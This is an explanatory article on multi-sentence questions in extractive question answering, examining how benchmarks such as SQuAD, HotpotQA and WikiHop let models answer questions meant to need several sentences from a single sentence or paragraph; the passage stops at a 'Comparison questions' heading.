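# Multi-sentence questions in extractive question answering, and whether models answer them from a single sentence

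## What makes a question need more than one sentence?

In extractive question answering, a computer system reads a text and answers a question about it by copying out a span, or stretch of words, from the text. The context is all the text the system is given with the question, and it may be one passage or several paragraphs. Researchers have relied heavily on this task since about 2016 to measure how well machines read, partly because a program can mark the answers. A multi-sentence question is one whose writer intends it to need information from at least two sentences of the context. Such questions are supposed to test whether a system can put facts together, not just find the sentence that most resembles the question. How well these questions do so is disputed, because many of them can be answered using only one sentence.

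Take an invented passage of six sentences:

> (1) The Harrow Lighthouse stands on the northern tip of Skell Island. (2) The engineer Ada Brandt designed it in 1871. (3) Brandt grew up in the fishing port of Tolm. (4) The lamp burned whale oil at first. (5) In 1902 the keepers switched to paraffin. (6) The Corran Lighthouse, on the southern shore, dates from 1864.

"What did the lamp burn at first?" is a single-sentence question because sentence 4 contains the answer, "whale oil", and the reader needs little else from the passage. "Where did the designer of the Harrow Lighthouse grow up?" is a multi-sentence question. Sentence 2 identifies the designer as Ada Brandt, if the reader understands that "it" means the lighthouse in sentence 1. The reader then needs sentence 3 to learn that she grew up in Tolm.

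### Scoring an answer

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, scored answers in two ways that later benchmarks took over. Exact match gives credit only if the system's span is identical to a reference answer, leaving aside punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "Tolm" and the system copies "the fishing port of Tolm". Without "the", four words remain, and one of them is in the reference, so precision is 1/4. The reference has a single word and the system found it, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

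$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the F1 score is 40 and the exact match score is 0, for an answer that any teacher would accept. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the benchmark's score is the average over all questions. People scored only 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1 in SQuAD because they disagreed about how much text to highlight. In a typical case, one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough".

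Both scores depend only on the words of the answer, so a system that copies "Tolm" gets 100 whichever sentences it used, even if it guessed.

### How sentences depend on each other

The simplest link between sentences is a reference, such as the pronoun "it" in sentence 2. A description can also refer to someone named in another sentence. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016), a benchmark of questions on CNN articles, gives the example of a question about where Brittanee Drexel is from. One sentence mentions the mother of a 17-year-old student from Rochester, New York, and only the next sentence names Drexel.

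In a bridge question, one fact identifies an entity and a second fact about that entity gives the answer. The Tolm question is an example, with Ada Brandt as the bridge. A comparison question, such as "Which lighthouse is older, Harrow or Corran?", also needs two facts, here the dates in sentences 2 and 6, but each can be found without the other.

Some answers are lists whose items appear in different sentences. The answer to "Which fuels has the lamp burned?" combines "whale oil" from sentence 4 with "paraffin" from sentence 5. No single span covers that answer, so a benchmark that allows one span per question has to omit or narrow such questions. In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) avoided this restriction by using answer options instead of spans in their MultiRC benchmark.

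Some links between sentences are looser. *Machine Comprehension with Discourse Relations* (Narasimhan and Barzilay, 2015) discusses a children's story in which Sally puts on her shoes and, in the next sentence, goes outside to walk. To explain why she put on her shoes, the reader has to infer a causal connection that neither sentence states.

Many researchers write about "multi-hop" questions instead. A hop is one reasoning step that takes one piece of information from the text, and a multi-hop question is meant to need several. The two categories overlap a good deal (the Tolm question belongs to both), but one counts sentences and the other counts reasoning steps. "Who designed the Harrow Lighthouse?" draws on two sentences because of the pronoun, though most people would call it one hop. Conversely, if the passage read "Ada Brandt, who grew up in Tolm, designed the Harrow Lighthouse", the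 Tolm question would still take two steps, but both would use the same sentence. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses "multi-hop" more narrowly, only for reasoning with information from more than one document, which would exclude every question about the lighthouse passage.

### Intention, necessity and use

Saying that a question needs several sentences can mean any of three things: the writer intended it to need them (intention), no single sentence in the context is enough to pick out the right answer (necessity), or a particular system's answer depended on information from several sentences (use). Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another.

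The Tolm question has intention but lacks necessity and use. The passage mentions only one place where anybody grew up, so a reader who reads each sentence in isolation will find a single candidate and answer "Tolm". This reader has no proof that Brandt designed the lighthouse, but the scoring doesn't require proof, so necessity fails. A system that looks for a place name near the words "grew up" will also score 100 without using sentences 1 and 2, and in that case use fails too. This is a single-sentence shortcut, a way to reach the right answer from one sentence when the question was supposed to need several.

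Now add a seventh sentence: "The first keeper, Jonas Hale, grew up in the market town of Esk." The question is the same, and so are the sentences that properly support its answer, but there are now two candidate towns and only sentence 2 can decide between them. Necessity therefore depends on the whole context, including text that has no part in the answer. (A person who gets sentence 3 and nothing else would still say "Tolm", so it matters how a test hides the rest of the passage.)

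Even when a question needs more than one sentence, a system may answer it correctly without combining them. A system that always picks the first town in the text gets this question right without connecting any sentences. Over many questions of the same form it would be right perhaps half the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence about how a system works. A system may well also combine three sentences when one would have been enough. And if Ada Brandt were a real engineer, a language model might answer from its training data without using any sentence in the text.

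### How rare such questions were

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, set the pattern for large extractive benchmarks. Paid online workers wrote 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the paragraph. The instructions encouraged them to ask hard questions in their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. Questions did not have to draw on more than one sentence.

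Few questions in SQuAD need more than one sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of them by hand and put 13.6% under multiple-sentence reasoning, a category that included questions where the reader only had to resolve a simple pronoun. In their example, the question asks what collection certain galleries at London's V&A museum hold, and the relevant sentence begins with "They hold". A reader who saw only that sentence would probably get the answer, so 13.6% may overstate the share of questions that need more than one sentence. Their own statistical model, which relied on matching words and grammatical patterns, found the sentence with the answer 79.3% of the time. Its main difficulty was choosing the exact words within that sentence. Its F1 was 51.0, far below the human 86.8, though newer models had passed the human figure by the end of 2018.

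Papers on multi-sentence questions often repeat three other figures for their share: about 12% in SQuAD, 2% in CNN/Daily Mail and 25% in RACE. Khashabi and colleagues, for instance, take all three from *RACE* by Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), who produced only the RACE figure themselves. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, so it is not an extractive benchmark. The SQuAD figure comes from Trischler and colleagues, who labelled 1,000 questions each from SQuAD and their own NewsQA. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) is the source of the 2%, which is based on a sample from the CNN half only. In that task, a program blanks out a name in a news article's summary, and the system has to restore it.

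| Benchmark | Questions needing several sentences | Questions labelled | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 13.6% | 192 | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| SQuAD | 11.9% | 1,000 | Trischler and colleagues |
| NewsQA | 20.7% | 1,000 | Trischler and colleagues |
| CNN | 2% | 100 | Chen and colleagues |
| RACE | 25.8% | 500 | Crowdworkers for Lai and colleagues |

These numbers are less comparable than they look. The CNN figure is based on only two questions out of 100, so the true share could plausibly be as high as 7%. The labelling rules also differed for questions that fitted more than one category. Chen and colleagues chose the earliest category on a list that began with exact word matches, which lowers the multi-sentence share, while Trischler and colleagues chose the most demanding category, which raises it. Some of the difference between CNN and SQuAD may therefore come from the labelling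 rules. Still, multi-sentence questions are a clear minority in every count.

Chen and colleagues answered 73.6% of the CNN questions correctly with a fairly simple neural network. They thought little room for improvement remained, since about a quarter of the questions they sampled were ambiguous or spoiled by processing errors. They concluded that systems at the time mostly found one relevant sentence and took the answer from it. If that is enough for a near-maximal score, the score doesn't measure whether a system can combine facts from several sentences.

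### The gap on MCTest

*MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013), an older and smaller benchmark, deliberately tried to include harder questions. It contains 660 short children's stories, each with four multiple-choice questions. The writer of each question marked whether answering it needs one sentence of the story or several, so the labels record what the writers intended.

Khashabi and colleagues cite accuracies on MCTest of about 83% for single-sentence questions and 60% for multi-sentence ones as evidence that multi-sentence questions are harder. The figures come from Narasimhan and Barzilay, whose result is narrower than the citation suggests. They tested several models on two sets of stories, but both figures are for one model on the smaller set, which has 240 test questions. That model assumes that a single sentence answers every question, so we would expect it to do worse on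 multi-sentence questions.

| Model | Test questions | Single-sentence accuracy | Multi-sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes one sentence | 240 | 83.25% | 60.35% |
| Relates pairs of sentences | 240 | 82.36% | 65.23% |
| Assumes one sentence | 600 | 70.58% | 57.77% |
| Relates pairs of sentences | 600 | 68.38% | 59.90% |

Multi-sentence questions are harder in every row, but on the larger set the gap shrinks from 23 points to 13 for the first model and to between 8 and 9 for the second. A model designed around single sentences answered 60% of the questions whose writers thought they needed more, while guessing among four options would get 25%. Some of that success could come from ruling out silly options, but some comes from mislabelled questions. When Narasimhan and Barzilay had annotators mark the relevant sentences for the 240 questions, some "multiple" questions turned out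 to need only one sentence, and some "single" questions needed more.

### HotpotQA

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues collected 112,779 questions meant to require more than one document. Each crowdworker saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and had to write a question that required both. For bridge questions, which made up roughly three quarters of the requests, one article linked to the other. One such question asks which team the most valuable player of a 2015 basketball tournament plays for. One paragraph names the player as Buddy Hield, and the other says he plays for the Sacramento Kings. For comparison questions, the two articles came from one of 42 lists of similar things.

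The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called supporting facts, and a system can be scored separately on identifying them. Most answers are spans, but a small share are yes/no answers to comparison questions. Yang and colleagues added the yes/no form partly because they had noticed that some comparison questions could be answered from one article. For example, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" requires only the Iron Maiden article, whereas asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both.

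The benchmark has two settings. In the distractor setting, the context is ten paragraphs in random order, made up of the two "gold" paragraphs that the worker saw and eight distractors that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia using the question as its query. In the open-domain ("full wiki") setting, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all of the more than five million Wikipedia articles. The first baseline model reached an answer F1 of 59.0 with distractors and 34.4 in the open-domain setting, compared with 91.4 for people on a sample of 1,000 questions. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *KGCaRe* (2026), a paper on question answering with language models and automatically built knowledge graphs, reports results on 500 of its development questions.

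Yang and colleagues knew that telling workers to use both paragraphs would not always work, so they sampled questions from the most productive workers. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they moved that worker's questions into a training-only set of 18,089. They then set aside another 56,814 questions that their own model answered with high confidence, and drew the development and test questions from the rest. This second filter made the test hard for a 2018 model, but it did not ensure that the questions needed both paragraphs. They checked 100 development and test questions by hand and judged that about 6% could be answered from one paragraph. But they did not have anyone try each question with one paragraph hidden, and later experiments that did hide a paragraph found shortcuts in far more than 6% of questions.

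## Can a reader who sees each sentence separately find the answer?

In a partial-input test, a model or a person answers a question without some of the evidence the question is supposed to need. If the answer is still right, the question probably didn't need that evidence. In 2018 and 2019, researchers applied this test to sentences, first with crude rules of thumb and then with a model that cannot pass information between sentences.

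### Two rules of thumb

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) looked for easy questions in 12 benchmarks. One of their examples is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?", from a SQuAD passage about the film *Spectre*. The word "when" calls for a date, and the passage contains only one, November 2014, so a system can answer after reading just that word of the question. Even if there were other dates, a system could find the right sentence by matching words, because that sentence shares five words with the question and the other two share none.

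Their first heuristic covers questions that a system can answer by recognizing what type of thing they ask for. To find these questions, they gave a model only the first one, two or four words of each question. For extractive benchmarks the model was BiDAF, a neural network from 2017 that compares every word of the text with every word of the question. Its F1 on SQuAD was 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. So the rest of the question usually matters, but for 22.4% of SQuAD questions two words were enough for a score of at least 50. According to *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022), Sen and Saffari found in 2020 that BERT, a stronger language model, can also answer questions without seeing most of their words.

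The second heuristic is word matching. Sugawara and colleagues counted how often the question's words appeared in each sentence of the context, ignoring word endings and very common words, and checked whether the sentence with the most matches contained the answer. It did for 76.3% of questions in SQuAD, where a passage has only about five sentences, and for 46.3% in NewsQA, where articles average 30 sentences.

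They called a question hard if the model scored zero with two words and the best-matching sentence lacked the answer, and easy otherwise. The share of hard questions ranged from 12.5% to 66.4% across the 12 benchmarks, and the models did worse on the hard questions in every benchmark.

Much of that drop follows from how hard questions are defined, though. A question counts as hard only if the same model got it wrong when the question was cut to its first two words, so the definition selects for questions that this model tends to get wrong. Accuracy on the hard questions was below chance on all five multiple-choice benchmarks. On MCTest it was 4.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The drop is therefore poor evidence that hard questions require more reading.

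### How often did the hard questions need several sentences?

The better evidence comes from 720 questions that Sugawara and colleagues labelled themselves, 30 easy and 30 hard from each benchmark. The annotator knew the correct answer but not the question's group or the model's prediction. They set aside questions that were unsolvable, ambiguous, or had only one candidate answer (as the original Tolm question would). For the remaining 569, they noted whether choosing the right candidate required more than one sentence. They counted a subordinate clause as a sentence, which makes the figures higher than if they had counted only full sentences.

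| Benchmark | Format | Share of hard questions | Easy questions needing several sentences | Hard questions needing several sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Span | 15.7% | 5 of 22 | 4 of 23 |
| AddSent (SQuAD with misleading sentences added) | Span | 25.4% | 7 of 27 | 9 of 25 |
| NewsQA | Span | 30.0% | 5 of 14 | 3 of 18 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | Span | 59.8% | 7 of 20 | 7 of 19 |
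| WikiHop (multi-hop questions) | Span | 36.9% | 8 of 14 | 8 of 10 |
| MS MARCO (search queries) | Free answer | 12.5% | 2 of 28 | 4 of 29 |
| NarrativeQA (story summaries) | Free answer | 28.2% | 8 of 28 | 14 of 30 |
| MCTest | Multiple choice | 62.4% | 14 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| RACE | Multiple choice | 58.8% | 17 of 29 | 23 of 30 |
| MCScript (everyday activities) | Multiple choice | 27.1% | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
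| ARC Easy (science exams) | Multiple choice | 53.9% | 2 of 28 | 3 of 21 |
| ARC Challenge (science exams) | Multiple choice | 66.4% | 0 of 15 | 2 of 19 |

In 10 of the 12 benchmarks, the hard questions needed several sentences more often than the easy ones. Across all benchmarks, 38% of the hard questions and 26% of the easy ones needed several sentences. But the whole difference comes from the free-answer and multiple-choice benchmarks. In the five with span answers, about a third of the valid questions in both groups needed several sentences (31 of 95 hard ones and 32 of 97 easy ones). So for extractive question answering, the two heuristics did not separate the questions that need several sentences from the ones that don't. Some questions that people judged to need several sentences were still easy for a system that only matched words or answer types.

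Sugawara and colleagues wanted question writers to keep the heuristics in mind from the start. They did not recommend deleting the easy questions, because such filtering can introduce its own biases.

### WikiHop, a benchmark built from links

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, designed WikiHop so that no single document would state the answer. A program assembled the dataset's 51,318 questions from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database of facts. The program starts from a fact, such as that the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in India, and blanks out "India" to get a query: "Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?". It keeps the query only if the article about the gardens doesn't state the answer. Then it follows links from that article, through chains of up to three documents, to other articles that mention possible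 answers. The article on Mumbai mentions India, while the one on the Arabian Sea also mentions Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. The opening paragraphs of the visited articles become the context, and the countries they mention become the answer options. An average question has about 14 documents and 20 options.

This procedure guarantees that a chain of documents leads to the answer, but a reader may not need the whole chain. Welbl and colleagues showed crowdworkers the answer and the documents leading to it. When the workers thought the text supported the answer, they said one document was enough in 44.1% of cases. For example, a text calling Witold Cichy a "Polish footballer" strongly suggests his country of citizenship, so a reader doesn't need to look up which country he was born in. Welbl and colleagues also checked 100 questions by hand and judged that a single document was enough for only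 9%. The gap probably reflects how strictly people treat a strong hint, and agreement among the crowdworkers was only fair.

The construction also left statistical clues. If the article on London was in the context, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the query. A program that used only which documents tend to accompany which answers scored 74.6%. To weaken this clue, Welbl and colleagues discarded more than nine tenths of the training questions, which lowered the program's score to 36.7%. Choosing the most common answer for each kind of query still scored 38.8%, against 11.5% for random choice. They therefore also released a masked version, in which placeholders such as "MASK7" replace the names of the options. Choosing the most common answer scores only 12.0% there, about the same as guessing.

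### The sentence-factored test

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tested WikiHop, HotpotQA and SQuAD with a trained model rather than fixed rules. Its sentence-factored model has to choose the sentence that contains the answer, scoring each one without access to the others.

In the simpler version, a neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, or vector, $h_q$, and does the same separately for each sentence $s_i$, giving $h_{s_i}$. The score of a sentence measures how well its vector fits the question's, using a table of weights $W$ that the model learns in training:

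$$S_i = h_{s_i}^{\top} W h_q$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

If the model gives sentence 3 of the lighthouse passage ("Brandt grew up in the fishing port of Tolm") a score of 2 and each of the other five sentences a score of 0, sentence 3 gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+5)$, or about 0.60. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the logarithm of the total probability of the sentences that contain the answer. In the test, the model picks the sentence with the highest score, and its choice counts as correct if that sentence contains the answer.

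The softmax step compares scores from different sentences, but the model processes each sentence without information from the others. If the passage also has the sentence about Jonas Hale growing up in Esk, the model must choose between Tolm and Esk without using sentence 2 to identify Brandt as the designer.

The stronger version, Factored BiDAF, compares the question's words with each sentence's words before computing the score. It still treats every sentence separately.

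| Benchmark | Random sentence | Simple factored model | Factored BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 70.0% | 88.0% |

Chen and Durrett concluded that more than half of the questions in HotpotQA and WikiHop do not require multi-hop reasoning. They reached this conclusion for HotpotQA's development set even though Yang and colleagues had already removed from it the questions their own model answered confidently.

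One HotpotQA question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is meant to combine two sentences, one saying that the family is known for The Oberoi Group and another saying that "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." But the second sentence shares "Oberoi", "hotel", "company", "head" and "office" with the question, while the first shares only "Oberoi", "family" and "hotel". A reader who sees each sentence separately can therefore pick the right one by word overlap alone, and Delhi is the only city in it. The question would be much harder to answer from one sentence if the company had a different name from the family and the context described several hotel companies.

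Word overlap can't explain the result for WikiHop, however. Sugawara and colleagues found that the best-matching sentence contained the answer for only 4.2% of WikiHop questions. This is expected, because the sentences that name the subject of the query tend to be in its own article, and the program had made sure that this article didn't state the answer. Yet Factored BiDAF found an answer sentence for 66.1%. It may have learned which answers are likely for a given kind of query and picked sentences that mention them. The test with shortened questions also suggests this. A WikiHop query begins with the kind of fact it asks for, such as "country of citizenship", and BiDAF's F1 was 47.5 with only this first part and 49.3 with the name of the person or place as well.

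### Leaving out the text altogether

Chen and Durrett also tested a baseline without any documents, which scores each answer option against the question the same way the simple model scores sentences. It reached 59.7% on the unmasked version of WikiHop, while three published systems that used the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. In one example, the query is about a person's employer, and only one option, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, is an organization that could employ someone.

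WikiHop is multiple-choice and HotpotQA is mostly span-based, so the researchers wanted to know how much the format mattered. They made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA by pairing each correct answer with nine random entities from the documents. They compared the no-context baseline with two models that read the text, BiDAF++ (an improved BiDAF) and a memory network, which goes over the text several times to collect information from different places.

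| Model | HotpotQA with ten options | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 68.0% | 59.7% |
| Memory network, trained on options | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| BiDAF++, trained on options | 70.0% | 61.3% |
| BiDAF++, trained on spans | 76.0% | 59.9% |

The models trained on options scored only about two points higher with the text than without it. Chen and Durrett admit that random options make the test easy, because few of them will even be the right type of thing. When they added more options, every model's accuracy fell, but the no-context baseline still did about as well as the others.

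They recommend span answers because a short list of options gives a model extra information, and it can learn which options go with which questions instead of learning to use the text. A span-based model has to choose among all the phrases in the text. On HotpotQA, BiDAF++ did six points better on the multiple-choice test after training on spans than after training on the options, but span training gave no advantage on WikiHop. They advise anyone who uses multiple choice to run a no-context baseline first.

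Span answers remove only the clues that come from a list of answer options. The sentence-factored model reached 57.2% on the ordinary version of HotpotQA, which uses span answers, so the span format doesn't force a model to combine sentences.

Multiple-choice benchmarks still have this weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick answers from the options alone, without the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gets 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%. They propose having models answer in their own words and a second model compare each answer with a reference answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such benchmarks, distinguishes two ways a model can succeed without the question. Given the options Styrofoam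 plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it has worked out that the question is probably about recycling. *BenchMarker* treats the second as less of a problem, since the model is then in effect answering the intended question.

WikiHop is still in use. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) evaluates language models on the unmasked version, where a model can reach 60% accuracy while reading very little of the text.

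### What finding the right sentence proves

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, set out the logic of tests like these. If even one model answers a question correctly both with the full input and with something removed, the question can be solved without what was removed. If the model fails, nothing follows, because a better model might succeed. A weak model is therefore good enough to expose shortcuts, but it can't certify that a question has none. (A lucky guess also counts as a success, so the rate over many questions has to be well above chance.)

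The sentence-factored test falls short of this standard because the model only has to locate a sentence, which is easier than extracting the right words from it. Suppose the lighthouse passage said, "Brandt grew up in Tolm and Hale in Esk." The model would get full credit for choosing this sentence, although a reader would still need sentence 2 to choose between the towns. Chen and Durrett grant that their method may therefore overestimate what a single-sentence system could do on HotpotQA. They say such cases are a minority and cite the hand-labelled sample of Yang and colleagues. That sample is weak support because it sorts questions by type of reasoning and doesn't count the plausible answers in each sentence.

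Another source of overestimation is that the model gets credit for any sentence containing the answer, even one that mentions India for an unrelated reason. A HotpotQA context has about 41 sentences, so a random hit rate of 5.4% implies that the answer appears in roughly two of them. The same calculation gives nearly four for WikiHop.

On the other hand, the networks were weak by later standards, and a stronger model limited to single sentences might well find more answers. The true share of HotpotQA questions that one sentence can answer could therefore be higher or lower than 57.2%. The 31-point gap between HotpotQA and SQuAD doesn't measure the share that needs several sentences either, because SQuAD passages are much shorter, which makes it easier to find the right sentence.

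I think the result shows that a system may not need both paragraphs to find the answer to a question written for two. For a large part of HotpotQA, something in the answer sentence itself distinguishes it from the other sentences. The result doesn't show whether any particular system exploits this. Chen and Durrett note that ordinary BiDAF++ does worse than Factored BiDAF and may just be good at single sentences, but they are comparing BiDAF++'s F1 of 56.5 for extracting answers with Factored BiDAF's accuracy of 57.2% for finding sentences, which is a different task.

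Later work on HotpotQA supports the narrower claim about locating evidence. In *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*, Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020) used BERT to score sentences one at a time. For 90% of questions, the ten best-scoring sentences included all the supporting facts. When BERT also saw the rest of each sentence's paragraph, the top six were enough for the same share. A second model then read the selected sentences together and extracted the answer. With language models of equal size, this pipeline scored about two F1 points higher than single-paragraph BERT, which looks for the answer in each paragraph separately. Finding the evidence in HotpotQA thus seems to require little combining of information across sentences, and reading the evidence together helps only modestly.

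Questions with shortcuts can also affect what a model learns. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of several thousand SQuAD questions. A model could answer one version with a shortcut like those of Sugawara and colleagues, while the other usually required it to recognize a paraphrase. In one experiment, BiDAF reached an F1 of 69 on harder test questions when trained only on the harder version, but 55 when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. The models also learned the shortcut questions earlier in training. The experiment tested paraphrase recognition, so it is only indirect evidence about combining sentences, but it is a reason for benchmark builders to worry about shortcuts in training questions as well as test questions.

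## Why can one paragraph answer a question written for two?

The sentence-factored test only required a model to locate the sentence with the answer, while a test from the same year required the answer itself. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads one paragraph at a time and ran it on HotpotQA, where each question comes with two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. They also had people answer questions with a gold paragraph missing, then examined the questions by hand to see what revealed the answers.

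### A model that reads each paragraph alone

The model, single-paragraph BERT, runs once for each of the ten paragraphs. Each time, BERT receives the question followed by one paragraph and turns every word into a vector. The model takes the largest value in each position across these vectors and multiplies the result by learned weights to get four scores. Three rate the possible kinds of answer: a phrase from the paragraph, "yes" or "no". The fourth, $y_{\text{empty}}$, rates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. Separately, the model picks the best phrase in the paragraph by estimating where an answer would start and end.

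Each paragraph $i$ therefore gives one candidate answer and one "no answer" score. The final answer is the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score:

$$j = \arg\min_i \; y^{\,i}_{\text{empty}}$$

In training, the target for this score is 0 for the paragraph that contains the answer and 1 for the others. The model processes each of the ten paragraphs separately and then compares their scores, so it cannot take a name from one paragraph and look for it in another.

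Single-paragraph BERT nevertheless reached an answer F1 of 67.08, close to the best systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard in March 2019.

| System | F1 with distractors | F1 in the open-domain setting |
|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph BERT | 67.08 | 38.40 |
| HotpotQA baseline | 58.28 | 34.36 |
| DFGN + BERT | 68.49 | – |
| DecompRC | 69.63 | 40.65 |
| BERT Plus | 69.76 | – |
| Cognitive Graph | – | 48.87 |

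(The first two rows are scores on the development set and the others on the hidden test set, so small differences mean little.)

Part of single-paragraph BERT's nine-point lead over the baseline must come from BERT itself, which the baseline did not have. DFGN + BERT and DecompRC are a better comparison because they also used BERT and were designed for multi-hop questions. They scored less than three points higher than single-paragraph BERT. When Yang and colleagues gave their baseline only the supporting facts, its F1 was 66.98, about the same as single-paragraph BERT scored with all the distractors present and no way to connect the two gold paragraphs.

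An F1 of 67 includes partial credit and lucky guesses, so it doesn't mean that 67% of the questions have a single-paragraph shortcut. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) counted questions instead in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, the paper that introduced DecompRC. Using BERT models trained only on single-hop data, they classed 3,426 of the 7,405 development questions (46%) as solvable in a single hop. Those models weren't trained on the harder HotpotQA questions, and a model that was might well solve more.

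### People with a paragraph missing

In the human test, graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions. Min and colleagues gave one group all ten paragraphs and another group nine, leaving out the gold paragraph that doesn't contain the answer. In a typical bridge question, that paragraph identifies the entity the question is about. The group with ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1, and the group with nine scored 82.06.

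Keeping the distractors matters because the students still had to choose among nine paragraphs. But different people answered the two versions, so differences between the groups could have caused some of the five-point gap or hidden part of a larger one.

A later experiment with a model found an even smaller gap. According to the survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a model with all the supporting passages got 50.96% of HotpotQA answers exactly right, and a model with only the answer passage got 49.43%. Giving the model only the answer passage makes the test easier, because there are no other passages from which it could pick a wrong answer.

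### What gives the answer away

Min and colleagues then classified 100 bridge questions, taking the distractors into account. They set aside 4 because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous.

Only 27 of the questions needed both paragraphs. One was about the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. The distractors describe other universities, so a reader has to find out where he taught before picking a city.

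Another 35 had weak distractors. In one, the reader must name the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The reader is supposed to find out who played the part, but only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the reader can answer without knowing who was in the film.

In 26 questions, part of the question was redundant. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder, and the paragraph about the company names him, so the description of him isn't needed. The lighthouse question would have the same redundancy if it read "Where did Ada Brandt, the designer of the Harrow Lighthouse, grow up?"

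The last 8 never combined two facts in the first place, such as "When was Poison's album 'Shut Up, Make Love' released?"

So 69 of the 100 questions had a single-paragraph shortcut. (With a sample this size, the true share of bridge questions that need both paragraphs could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 36%.) Yang and colleagues had estimated that only 6% of questions were single-paragraph, which is close to the 8% here that never combined two facts. They probably judged mostly by how a question was put together. Weak distractors are easy to overlook that way, because the problem is in the other eight paragraphs.

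The two large categories need different fixes. Better distractors, such as a paragraph about another actress who became an ambassador, could fix the question about the actress. The Kaiser question itself has to change, because no distractor can give the company a different founder.

### The bonobo question

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect. The reader is meant to learn from a paragraph about the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that it protects the habitat of bonobos, and then from a paragraph about the bonobo that it was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

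The eight distractor paragraphs are about a nature reserve in northern France, a French commune with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe, and several reserves and small islands in the Caribbean. The paragraph on one island mentions goats, but none of the eight is about a kind of animal, so a reader who has never heard of Lomako can still find the former name in the paragraph about the bonobo.

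The distractors look like this because the search program chose them using TF-IDF, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query was the question, which contains "Réserve Naturelle" but not "bonobo", since working out the animal is the point. The search therefore returned plenty of rivals for the first paragraph on the intended route and none for the second, which has the answer. The same is likely to happen with any bridge question that doesn't name its bridge, if the distractors come from a search on the question's own words.

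Often a model doesn't need the whole question. Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, and single-paragraph BERT still scored 52.13. For the bonobo question, those five words are "What is the former name", and only one of the ten paragraphs gives a former name for an animal.

Guessing also helps. If the students with nine paragraphs had failed every question that needed both, and 27% of their questions did, their score should have dropped by about 24 points, but it dropped by 5. People choosing between two or three universities will sometimes pick the right one, and some of the students may have already known the answer. Min and colleagues mention that a single-hop model could also gain from guessing between a few options of the right type, but they did not measure how much.

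Prior knowledge is a much bigger problem with current language models. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for evidence, describes HotpotQA as increasingly viewed as near-solved, partly because of its shortcuts and partly because models have memorized so much of Wikipedia. Google's Gemini did surprisingly well on it with no context. Models also rely less on evidence in the context than the benchmark's design implies. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed one needed piece of evidence from HotpotQA questions that current models had answered correctly, and the models then failed only 16.6% of the time on average.

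### Comparison questions

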